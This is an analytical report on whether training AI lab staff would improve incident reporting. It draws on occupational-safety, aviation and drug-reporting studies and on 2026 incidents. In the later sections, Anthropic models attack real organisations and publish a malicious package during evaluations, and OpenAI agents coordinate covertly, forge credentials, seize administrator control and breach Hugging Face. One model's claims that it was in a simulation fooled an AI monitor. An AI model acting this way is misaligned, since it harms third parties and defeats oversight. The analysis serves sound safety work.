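The best evidence that short training can change what people do at work comes from research on courses that teach nurses, farmers and warehouse workers about hazards that can injure them the same day. The phishing courses mostly taught office staff to avoid a trick they already knew about, in jobs where a mistake rarely hurts the person who makes it.

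In *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2012) found 22 randomised trials published between 1996 and November 2007. They could establish the number of sessions for 34 of the courses. Of these, 23 had only one session, and many sessions lasted less than an hour.

The reviewers set aside results with serious flaws, which left seven trials with usable results on behaviour or health. In the table, a positive figure means the trained group did better, and a dash means the trial had no usable result.

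| Workers | Training | Behaviour (SMD) | Health (SMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish office staff | One feedback session on their working conditions, 38 to 85 minutes | 0.95 to 2.36 | −1.34 to −0.13 |
| American nurses | Self-paced computer course on blood-borne infection | 1.25 | – |
| American university computer users | Two three-hour sessions on posture and workstations | 1.16 | −0.12 and 0.27 |
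| Danish care-home staff | Skin-care programme taught through trained colleagues | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Canadian university clerical staff | Two three-hour sessions on workstations | 0.18 to 0.33 | – |
| Danish farmers | Safety check of the farm and a one-day course | Positive, size unknown | 0.06 |
| American supermarket workers | 15 minutes of practice with box cutters | – | 0.06 |

Across 13 results, the median effect of training on behaviour was 1.09 standard deviations, which would move an average worker to the 86th percentile of the untrained group. Robson and colleagues called this strong evidence that training changes behaviour. Across eight health results, the median effect was −0.04 standard deviations, and they called the evidence on injuries and illness insufficient.

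The direction of the behaviour result is more certain than its size. Six of the 13 figures come from the Swedish trial, which relied on questionnaires filled in by people who knew they had received the feedback. The median of the other seven figures is 0.33, below the 0.4 that the reviewers had set in advance as the smallest gain that would count. If each trial counts once, the median is about 1.2 with the Swedish trial and 0.8 without it. Questionnaires can't explain the whole result, though, because observers recorded the behaviour of the nurses and of both groups of university staff.

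The trial of nurses is the most encouraging one for an AI company, because it tested a computer course that people took alone, with problems to solve and feedback on their answers. Eight weeks later the trained nurses followed precautions against infection much more often, but the trial had only 60 nurses, so the confidence interval is wide, from about 0.7 to 1.8. The compulsory phishing courses had no comparable effect, even in their interactive version. One likely reason is that a nurse who skips her gloves risks her own health. Another is that she puts on gloves many times a shift, so a new habit can form before she forgets the course.

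Nearly all the behaviour in these trials was simple, physical and frequent. The trials also provide little evidence on compulsion. The one figure on compulsory courses comes from a study by Loosemore and Malouf, cited in *Virtual learning environment and its relationship with worker characteristics*. Construction workers' scores for attitudes to safety rose by only 3.78 per cent after mandatory training.

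### Does hands-on training work better?

Many safety trainers believe that people learn more from practice than from lectures, largely because of a 2006 review by the psychologist Michael Burke and colleagues. The review covered 20,991 workers in 95 quasi-experimental studies, which compare groups or periods without randomly assigning people to them. Burke's team sorted courses into three levels of engagement. The least engaging courses used lectures, pamphlets or videos, the middle level used programmed instruction and feedback, and the most engaging had workers watch a task done correctly and then practise it.

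Workers learned more and had fewer accidents, illnesses and injuries when courses were more engaging. According to *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*, Burke's team estimated that the most engaging methods were about three times as effective as the least engaging, but their results for safety performance at work were mixed.

Robson and colleagues found a much smaller effect. In three usable trials that compared a more engaging course with a less engaging one, the median difference in behaviour was 0.06 standard deviations. In one of the trials, on hearing protection, 2,219 car factory workers either worked through a half-hour interactive programme or watched a half-hour video.

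Burke's review compared the average result of all the lecture courses with the average result of all the hands-on courses. As with lectures and workshops for doctors, the gap could come from the tasks taught rather than the method. Robson's review compared two courses within the same trial, which removes most of this problem but left only three trials. All three used a single session, which in two of them lasted less than an hour, so these trials can't show what repeated practice would do.

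One longer trial did find a large difference. German nursing students who had seven sessions on skin care over three years had healthier skin than students who received a leaflet (standardized mean difference 0.60). The two groups differed in both the amount of teaching and the method, so either could be responsible.

The reviews' findings on injuries and illness are closer than their wording suggests. When Burke's team counted only studies with a comparison group, the average effect on health was 0.25, and only highly engaging courses produced it. Robson and colleagues call this effect small, but it exceeds the 0.15 they set as the threshold for a sufficient effect on health.

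*The Dread Factor*, a 2011 follow-up by Burke and colleagues, found that highly engaging training did considerably better than less engaging training where the hazard was severe, but the two did about equally well where it was mild. This could help to reconcile the two reviews, because hearing loss is gradual and frightens people less than a fall or an explosion. The paper still compares results across studies, so it has the same weakness as the 2006 review.

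Safety courses that include practice are a plausible but unproven choice for companies. *Effectiveness of OHS education and training* (2010) is a summary of Robson's review by the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian institute that helped run the review. It recommends training but not a particular type, because there were too few good studies.

### Why safer behaviour may not prevent accidents

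The health results in Robson's review are weak evidence against training. Five of the eight figures concern aches and pains among office staff, which have many causes besides posture. The trial on Danish farms comes closer to testing accident prevention. Its course included a meeting with injured farmers, and participants then reported their own injuries weekly for six months. The SMD of 0.06 has an interval of about −0.19 to 0.31, so the course could have had no effect or twice the effect the reviewers considered sufficient.

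A larger body of research also suggests that training alone prevents few accidents. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 safety measures for the Campbell Collaboration in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*. Engineering controls, such as guards on machines, reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when they worked without anyone at the site having to decide to use them. Measures aimed at a whole group or organisation also did better than those aimed at individuals.

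Dyreborg and colleagues concluded that training matters but is "not effective in the absence of other efforts". They rated the evidence on training itself as limited or insufficient, so their conclusion is a judgement based on the overall pattern of evidence, not a precise estimate. They noticed that the weaker programmes often tried to prevent every kind of injury without addressing particular hazards. A general course on AI risk would have the same fault.

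In *Learning to take action*, Deborah Weinstock and Craig Slatin (2012) objected to the whole approach of Robson's review. They argued that training should help workers gain the power to remove hazards, and that changing how workers behave around hazards is a less appropriate and less rigorous goal. On this view, teaching workers how to lift heavy boxes matters less than helping them gain the power to insist on a hoist.

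Robson, Schulte and colleagues (2013) replied in *Response to Weinstock and Slatin's (2012) critique of IWH-NIOSH systematic review* that the critics had misunderstood their views, particularly on training that empowers workers. They have a point, since their 2012 review states that training can help workers and managers become more active in improving protection. But its trials mostly measured how individuals used their own chairs, gloves and skin cream, so its strong evidence doesn't extend to workers who challenge their employer.

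The two sides agree more than they appear to in their exchange. In the Institute for Work & Health's *Training promotes safer practices*, Robson explains that workplaces are complex systems, and changing one part is unlikely to have a large impact unless the other parts serve the same goal. Weinstock and Slatin would add that someone needs the power to change those other parts.

Research since then hasn't resolved the matter. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), carried out by RAND Europe, examined 53 reviews published since 2015, 12 of them on education and training. Most of the reviews that graded their studies rated them moderate at best. Small samples, missing participants and self-reported results were common, and several reviewers thought these flaws had inflated the effects. Training seemed to raise farm workers' awareness and reduce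 their risky habits, but the report draws no general conclusion about what works across industries.

In one of the 53 reviews, only three of 90 evaluations of safety training measured accidents or injuries. The rest measured earlier steps towards preventing them, such as knowledge or safety climate (workers' shared sense of how much safety matters at their workplace). Few studies checked whether the earlier step led to the later one. In another review, five of 15 programmes had an explicit theory of how they would work, and only one of those five measured any part of its theory before and after the programme.

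### Teaching junior pilots to challenge the captain

For more than forty years, airlines have trained junior crew to object. This is a closer comparison than training on gloves and chairs for an engineer who has to tell her manager that a run should stop.

In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The first officer and the flight engineer had both mentioned the fuel, but neither pressed the point hard enough to change the captain's plan, and ten people died. US investigators recommended that airlines teach captains to involve their crews and other crew members to be assertive. The courses that followed became known as crew resource management (CRM). US airlines have had to give CRM training to pilots since 1998 and to cabin crew and dispatchers since 1999.

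Crew resource management (CRM) training covers communication, sharing work, making decisions under pressure and keeping track of what the aircraft is doing. Junior pilots learn to raise a concern in steps. A co-pilot worried about fuel might first ask how long the captain plans to wait, then point out that fifteen minutes of fuel remain, then say that they need to turn for the airport now. Many airlines also teach that if a captain fails to respond to two clear challenges about an immediate danger, the other pilot should take control. Captains learn to invite objections and answer them without punishing the person who spoke.

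Crews then rehearse in a flight simulator, flying a complete route in real time while an instructor introduces a fault. Afterwards they review what they said and did. The exercise tests whether a co-pilot will interrupt a busy, confident captain, which is much harder than agreeing in a classroom that co-pilots should.

Evaluations of CRM generally find that it improves attitudes and behaviour, but they have not established whether it reduces accidents. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) sorted 28 published evaluations from aviation, medicine, offshore oil and other fields by Kirkpatrick's four levels. Trainees generally liked the courses, results for learning and behaviour were mixed, and the effect on safety remained unknown. In 2008 Paul O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 studies and found large average effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium one on knowledge,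 but advised caution because there were so few studies.

Hospitals have copied CRM for operating theatres and emergency teams. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) found large effects on knowledge and behaviour in acute care, but only a small effect on attitudes and too little evidence to say whether patients did better. The teams often knew they were being assessed, so these results, like the teachers' scores, may show what people can do while watched.

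O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, examined whether crew resource management (CRM) training affected accidents in US naval aviation. Aviators thought the training useful, knew its content well and had positive attitudes towards it, but the rate of CRM-related mishaps from 1997 to 2007 gave no evidence that it was helping. The Illinois psychologists also gave their education good ratings after it became compulsory, but the outcome did not change.

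Accident rates are a poor test of a safety course because accidents are rare. Suppose a fleet has 40 serious mishaps in the five years before a course and 32 in the five years after it. A cut of a fifth would be a good result, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. If every pilot takes the course, there is also no untrained group to compare them with.

Airlines also use CRM alongside other safeguards, so even a clear fall in accidents would be hard to credit to the course. Pilots have to pass regular checks in a simulator or in the air, and those who fail can't fly until they retrain and pass. Checklists give the correct action for most faults, and flight recorders record what the crew did. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own errors confidentially to NASA, and regulators waive penalties for most unintentional violations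 that pilots report promptly.

Training in speaking up may do little for people who lack this kind of protection. *A Guide to the Design of Occupational Safety and Health Training* describes a pilot study in which Shrestha and Menzel added assertiveness training to a course on preventing falls for Latino construction workers in the United States. Few of the workers called the assertiveness training useful. Shrestha and Menzel suggest that the workers may have seen speaking up as a threat to their jobs, which they often put before safety. This finding is about the workers' opinions rather than their conduct, but it is a reasonable ground for caution about teaching people to take a risk that their employer has done nothing to reduce.

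### Which of these conditions an AI lab has

An AI lab could easily let engineers rehearse, because it already has records of real training runs. It could alter a few logs and ask engineers to work through them, which would cost far less than a flight simulator. Engineers could also practise reporting what they find to a colleague playing a manager who wants the run to continue.

Hazards are much harder to see in an AI lab than in a cockpit. A co-pilot can point to a fuel gauge that the captain can also read. A falsified log may look like any other log, and two competent engineers may disagree about whether the model deceived anyone or the software had a bug. Crew resource management (CRM) training helps a person who has noticed a hazard get others to act on it. An AI course would first have to teach people to recognise the hazard, and its examples would go out of date as models changed.

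In AI labs, the correct procedure is often unsettled too. Pilots argue about when to divert, but they agree on how to do it and on what happens when the fuel runs out. An AI course can teach reporting deadlines, but there is no agreed answer on how much evidence of deception should stop a training run that has already cost millions of dollars. Teaching staff to be assertive will lead them to argue more about such cases, but it won't teach them how to decide who is right.

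Feedback is also slower in an AI lab than in a flight simulator, where a crew that handles a fault badly finds out within the hour. An engineer who ignores a strange log may never learn whether it mattered, and if nothing goes wrong she may conclude that ignoring it was sensible. Planned exercises can correct this for the cases they include, because the instructor knows the right answer.

Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, so a captain who overrules a good objection may die as a result. An engineer's manager has to deal with a delay immediately, while the harm from a faulty model may fall on strangers months later. This difference is greater for objections raised just before a release. It is unclear whether Burke's finding about severe hazards would apply, since his studies concerned dangers to the workers themselves.

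The two-challenge rule may be the most useful part of CRM for a lab to copy, because it gives junior staff the authority to act as well as the words to use. A lab could decide that if a team leader dismisses the same safety concern twice, the engineer who raised it may pause the run or take the concern directly to someone outside the team. Staff would need a course to learn and practise the rule, but the course would achieve little if managers could ignore the rule without consequence.

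## Whether trained staff would report more incidents

The best trials of training in incident reporting involve doctors reporting harm from medicines. A doctor who suspects an adverse drug reaction can send a form to a regional or national centre, which looks for dangers too rare to have shown up before the drug went on sale. Reporting is usually voluntary, and few doctors do it.

*An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), by Adolfo Figueiras and colleagues, covered every doctor in the national health service in northern Portugal. The researchers randomly chose four areas, with 1,388 doctors, where trainers made one-hour visits in 2004. The 5,063 doctors in the other 11 areas had no visit.

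Before the visits, doctors in the four areas filed 7.6 reports per 1,000 doctors a year. The visits added about 90 reports per 1,000 doctors a year (confidence interval 55 to 126), which made reporting roughly ten times as common (relative risk 10.23, interval 3.81 to 27.51). The increase was largest in the first four months and remained statistically significant for a year.

Few short courses for professionals have had an effect nearly this large. The interval is wide partly because only four areas had the visits and doctors in the same area share hospitals and managers.

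The extra reports seem to have been about as sound as the earlier ones. Before the visits, 71 per cent of reports in the four areas concerned reactions that the drug had very probably caused, and among the extra reports the share was about 72 per cent. But only about a third of the extra reports were serious, compared with 57 per cent before. An AI lab that trained its engineers might also get more reports overall and a larger share of minor ones.

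### How long the gain lasts

*Effect of An Educational Intervention to Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar trial in north-west Spain that used group sessions, printed material and a reporting form.

| | Reports per 1,000 doctors a year, trained group | Relative risk (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.1 | – |
| First four months after | 51.7 | 2.31 (1.46 to 3.68) |
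| Next four months | 27.4 | 1.04 (0.61 to 1.77) |

By the second period, the trained doctors were reporting no more than they had before the course. The interval includes a gain of up to 77 per cent, but the most likely reading is that most of the benefit had disappeared within half a year.

Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the effect was moderate because Spanish doctors already reported fairly often. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Spanish doctors had probably not run out of reactions to report. The Portuguese doctors reached about 98 reports per 1,000, nearly twice the Spanish peak. The Portuguese visits may have been better teaching, since the trainers had designed them around gaps that an earlier study had found.

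Attendance was also poor in Spain, at 54 per cent in hospitals and 61 per cent in primary care. If the reporting rates cover everyone assigned to the training, and those who stayed away reported as often as before, the doctors who attended made about 41 more reports per 1,000 in the first four months, rather than 24. A mandate would bring in the others, though they might learn less.

For a lab, how quickly the effect of training fades matters more than how large it is at first. If engineers forget as fast as the Spanish doctors did, a yearly course would raise reporting for about a third of the year. A ten-minute refresher every few months might do more good than a longer annual module, although neither trial tested refreshers.

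### The pooled evidence

The Cochrane review *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) combined five trials of a teaching session with a reminder card and a report form. Trained doctors and pharmacists filed three times as many reports as untrained ones (relative risk 3.00, confidence interval 1.53 to 5.90). The five trials include the Portuguese and Spanish ones, so the review does not independently confirm their results.

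The reviewers have low certainty in this figure. The results differed far more than chance would explain, participants knew whether they had been trained, and in three of the trials the groups may have been reporting at different rates before the training. All five trials took place in northern Portugal or Spain, and Figueiras or his colleague Maria Herdeiro was an author of at least four, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work elsewhere.

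No study in the review counted false reports. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to copy the method, because a course that triples reports could also triple the time reviewers spend on false alarms.

The review includes some cheaper alternatives. In one study, adding questions about drug reactions to a hospital discharge form doubled reporting (relative risk 2.06, interval 1.11 to 3.83), also with low certainty. The result for letters and emails to family doctors and nurses (relative risk 1.28, interval 0.42 to 3.91) is consistent with reporting falling by more than half or nearly quadrupling. California accepts a yearly written notice of whistleblower rights, which is more like the letters than the visits.

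Evidence from hospitals on getting staff to report their own errors is weaker. In a 2012 Cochrane review of ways to increase incident reporting, Elena Parmelli and colleagues found four usable studies and drew no conclusion. Hospitals that teach staff to report medication errors usually see more reports afterwards, but few studies of this training used random assignment, and many of the hospitals introduced anonymous electronic forms or better feedback at the same time.

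### Why a tenfold rise can leave most events unreported

Before the visits, Portuguese doctors filed 7.6 reports per 1,000 doctors a year, or about one per doctor every 130 years. Afterwards the rate rose to about one per doctor every ten years. Both rates are very low for people who prescribe drugs every day.

The trial didn't measure how many reactions the doctors saw, so the share they reported is unknown. If each doctor saw one reportable reaction a year, the visits raised reporting from under 1 per cent of reactions to about 10 per cent. If each saw ten a year, reporting rose from 0.08 to 0.98 per cent.

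That last gain is 0.9 percentage points, about the same as the gain in reporting from the compulsory phishing courses that Rozema and Davis tested. The doctors' result looks like a success and the phishing result like a failure mainly because the doctors started from a much lower reporting rate. The comparison depends on an invented number of reactions, but it is a good reason to ask any company that announces a doubling of reports what share of incidents was reported before.

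A drug regulator may be able to spot a pattern even if only a small share of doctors report problems, because thousands of them prescribe the same medicine. At an AI lab, only one engineer may see the log of an incident, so no one else may be able to report it.

Doctors also have less reason than AI engineers to keep quiet. The drug is usually made by a company they don't work for, and a report has few drawbacks for the doctor beyond the time it takes, whereas an engineer would be reporting her own employer's model. The trials are therefore good evidence that teaching can help people who don't know what to report or have never thought of reporting, but poor evidence about people who have something to lose.

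### What AI developers must report

The company has the legal duty to report incidents, so an engineer's part is to make sure the company knows about them. The table follows Kodama and Chen's guide for lab staff.

| Rule | Event | Who must hear of it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of its weights; a catastrophic risk that comes about; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
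| California, SB 53 | Any such incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's list | The state | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | European AI Office | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | European AI Office | 5 days |
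| EU Code of Practice | A death | European AI Office | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | European AI Office | 15 days |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of it.

In California the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. It is unclear whether that means when an on-call engineer sees it or only when somebody senior understands it. Either way, a slow internal report uses up time the company may need, especially under the two-day and 24-hour limits.

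The EU Code also calls for an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. These reports must explain the root cause and the chain of events. Staff who delete logs or restart a machine to resume work could make that impossible, so a course should cover what to preserve as well as whom to tell.

Whether the law protects an employee who reports a danger depends on her job and where she works. California protects employees who assess or manage catastrophic risk if they have evidence of a specific and substantial danger and report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on the company's response to their report. General labour law protects other Californian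 employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, such as their employer violating its own published safety framework. An engineer with no risk duties who reports something dangerous but lawful may have neither protection.

New York's frontier AI rules are unusual in not protecting whistleblowers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In Europe, companies that signed the Code promise not to retaliate against staff who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has also given enforceable protection to staff whose contracts fall under EU law.

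### Three reasons for silence

An incident can go unreported because nobody notices it, because whoever notices it doesn't recognise it as reportable, or because they recognise it but decide to say nothing.

*Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents* (Polisena, Gagliardi and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 30 hospital studies and found that the recurring obstacles were fear of punishment, uncertainty about what to report and what would happen to the report, and lack of time. Uncertainty about what to report is a failure to recognize incidents, while the other obstacles mostly make people unwilling to report them. Failure to notice incidents rarely came up, but half of the studies were surveys, and respondents can't describe incidents they didn't notice.

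A course mainly helps staff recognise what to report. It can teach the categories of incident, show examples and explain that a suspicion is enough. It could also make staff a little more likely to notice incidents, by showing them where to look, and a little more willing to report them, by explaining their legal protection. But it can't ensure that anyone reads the logs, or change how managers treat staff who complain.

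### The incidents that nobody noticed at Anthropic

Several AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Their accounts are detailed enough to show which of the three problems caused the break-ins.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, and the models attacked three real organisations.

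One model, Opus 4.7, attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target and extracted credentials and several hundred rows of data. Another, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library for the programming language Python, and fifteen real systems installed it. The third, an unreleased research model, scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application.

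No employee reported any of this at the time. OpenAI announced a similar incident of its own on 21 July, which led Anthropic to search its records from 23 July. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests that day, had identified all three incidents by 24 July, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed either.

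In its fuller account of 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. Its July search had missed a set of transcripts (the records of what a model wrote and did), and staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, the evaluation group.

A trained engineer would probably not have reported any of the four incidents sooner, because nobody was reading the transcripts. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that for most tests it only ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. The first search covered 141,006 runs. Reading them at five minutes each would take one person about six years of full-time work. Five minutes is hardly enough for runs like those in the incidents, which lasted between 10 and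 34 hours.

Staff who happened to read the relevant parts of the transcripts might not have needed training to report what they saw, since most engineers would find the behavior odd enough to mention to somebody. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that the system it was attacking was real. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then spent a long time trying to get a phone number to open an email account.

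Training might have helped Anthropic assess the incidents afterwards. In July, it judged them closer to operational failures than alignment failures, meaning that the models had mostly behaved reasonably given what they had been told. By September, it had concluded that the models had ignored good evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. The company now thinks it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

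Specialists who knew that something serious had happened, and who had the evidence in front of them, had therefore misjudged what kind of incident it was. A course could teach engineers not to accept a model's own explanation of its conduct, but a course written in the spring would not have included this. Anthropic's researchers established it only after weeks of experiments in which they changed parts of the transcript and checked whether the model acted differently.

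### The warnings that staff saw at OpenAI

OpenAI's incident is a better case for training because its staff saw the signs. Its models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI published a technical report in August with a timeline that starts months earlier.

The agents (models working on long tasks with software tools) were supposed to have little or no contact with the outside world. In May they began using a software store that OpenAI ran for them as a sort of message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw other agents reach the internet without permission.

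On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents probing the network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the software store offline. Responders found the next day that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they shut it down, rebuilt it and told its maker about the flaw. The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day and got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to the agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

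People at OpenAI had noticed a warning sign more than six weeks before the break-in, and a second team had investigated another two weeks before it. The technical report acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on that admission. The problem seems mainly to have been a failure to recognise what was happening. The responders treated the July takeover as a security fault and dealt with it competently, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' cooperation.

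Unwillingness may also have contributed. Stopping a test delays work, and OpenAI has not published the reasons for the advice on 27 June. An on-call engineer who thinks "this is probably fine" may be uncertain, tired or reluctant to wake somebody up, and she may not know which.

If a course had given the on-call staff practice with a case in which agents secretly passed notes to each other, they might well have stopped the test or called someone more senior. But nobody had seen agents do this on such a scale, so a trainer would have had to invent the case.

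A course also needs a rule to teach. OpenAI is now writing one, with severity levels that trigger a response and a list of who may pause the work. Example triggers include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which had happened by 27 June. With such a rule, the on-call engineer would only have to match what she saw to a list. Medical courses have done fairly well at teaching simple tasks of this sort.

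CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will also alert staff to problems within 30 minutes. Faster alerts are useful, but the responders had already received an alert in June, two weeks before the break-in, and they let the test continue.

### Which of these events the law covers

The incidents also show that the legal categories would be hard to teach directly. None of the companies' accounts mentions a death or an injury, so most of California's list would not apply. The item on deception might apply to OpenAI, because its agents forged credentials to get past the company's controls. But a lawyer could argue that the agents deceived software and not the developer, or that the forgery did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. California's exclusion for tests designed to bring out deception might not apply, because these tests were designed to measure hacking.

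The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the break-in at Hugging Face better. It is less clear whether that category would cover the takeover of OpenAI's software store. If it did, and the five-day reporting period began on 5 July, the period would have ended the day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

An engineer on call at night can't settle questions like these and shouldn't be trained to try. It would be better to teach staff to report more readily to a named person inside the company when anything crosses a boundary, and to leave the legal classification to people with time and advice. This would produce more false alarms, which is another reason the medical trials should have counted them.

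### Monitoring software and the people behind it

Unlike training, software can address the failure to notice incidents. Anthropic tested two existing monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents. One, from its coding tool, blocks dangerous actions before they happen. The other flags suspicious transcripts afterwards.

| Incident | Actions the live monitor would have blocked | What the later review would have flagged |
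|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | 66% | About 1% of actions, but about 50% with the model's reasoning hidden |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| Research model breaks into an application | 7% | The incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had done |

The figures for Mythos 5 are the most worrying. Its repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor, also an AI model, to find nothing wrong. A human reviewer might have believed them too.

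Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company says it reliably catches the behaviour seen in these incidents. That is a fairly easy test, because the designers already knew what had gone wrong, and the next incident may look different.

Software that detects more possible incidents also gives staff more warnings to judge. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's automated checks were flagging faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than staff could deal with them. Reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. A course is most likely to help reviewers like these and the on-call staff at OpenAI. They see possible incidents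 every week, so they can use what they learn before they forget it, and the lab can tell them which of their judgements were wrong.

### Fear of blame

None of the companies' accounts describes an employee who recognised an incident and did not report it. That is weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because such an employee would be unlikely to come forward, and a company might not publish the story if she did.

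There are good reasons to expect some incidents to go unreported. Anthropic's incidents began with a mistake in setting up a test environment, so the first person to notice might have had to report her own error or a friend's. A report can also have large consequences, and engineers who have seen them may hesitate to make one. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped all work on the research model involved, and Axios reported that OpenAI had delayed the release of another model, Astra. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

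The whistleblower laws forbid a company to punish someone who makes a protected disclosure, but they do little about colleagues who resent a delay or a manager who quietly gives the next interesting project to somebody else. An engineer with an ambiguous log may also be unsure whether her suspicion is strong enough for the law to protect her.

Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", in which investigations aim to fix the system rather than find a culprit. American aviation goes further by waiving penalties for pilots who report promptly. A course can explain such a policy, and staff need to know about it before they can rely on it. But staff will probably judge the policy by what happened to the last person who admitted a mistake.

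Feedback may help with reporting as well as learning. The hospital studies that Polisena and colleagues reviewed suggest telling staff what happened to their reports. Some employees of large developers already get this through California's monthly updates, and a lab could easily do the same for all its staff.

### How much a course could add

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the three problems interact. Suppose a lab has 100 reportable events in a year. Its staff notice 40, recognise half of those as reportable, and report 70 per cent of the ones they recognise, so only 14 of the 100 events are reported.

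| | Noticed | Recognised | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 20 | 14 |
| Course raises recognition from 50% to 80% | 40 | 32 | 22 |
| Monitoring doubles the number noticed | 80 | 40 | 28 |
| Course and monitoring | 80 | 64 | 45 |
| Course, monitoring, and 90% willing to report | 80 | 64 | 58 |

On its own, the course adds eight reports, an increase of 60 per cent, but 78 of the 100 events remain unreported. With good monitoring in place, the same course adds 17 reports. A lab with little money for both should probably pay for the monitoring first, then train the people who respond to its alarms.

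The course in this example is also a good one that people remember all year. If its effect disappeared after four months, as seems to have happened in Spain, and the events were spread evenly over the year, the course would add about three reports without monitoring and about six with monitoring.

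## Whether trained engineers would change release decisions

An engineer can file an incident report on her own, but she can't decide whether to release a model. Executives make that decision at the leading AI companies, so a course for engineers could change it only by changing what the executives read, hear or have to answer.

### Who decides

The table summarises OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which describe how each company judges whether a model is too dangerous to release.

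| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Staff, sometimes with outside testers | Internal specialists, sometimes with outside testers |
| Write the assessment | Staff compile one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards | Internal specialists draft a Risk Report |
| Advise | Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders | Colleagues who criticise the draft, and usually outside experts |
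| Decide | The CEO or someone the CEO names | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy |
| Oversee | The board, which can reverse the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some directors |

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of its advisory group, can reject the group's recommendations and can make decisions without it. The board is more independent. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that the board's safety committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

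Anthropic's board and Trust normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. They must approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the dangers other companies' models already pose. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review, according to Anthropic's list of changes to the policy. Otherwise, Anthropic must seek one only when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a very high bar.

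The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific about people. If a model reaches one of the listed danger levels, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company releases the model only after a corporate governance body accepts that argument.

These arrangements change often. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In August the company announced that it was rewriting the framework.

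The US government now intervenes in releases too. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the scheme, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

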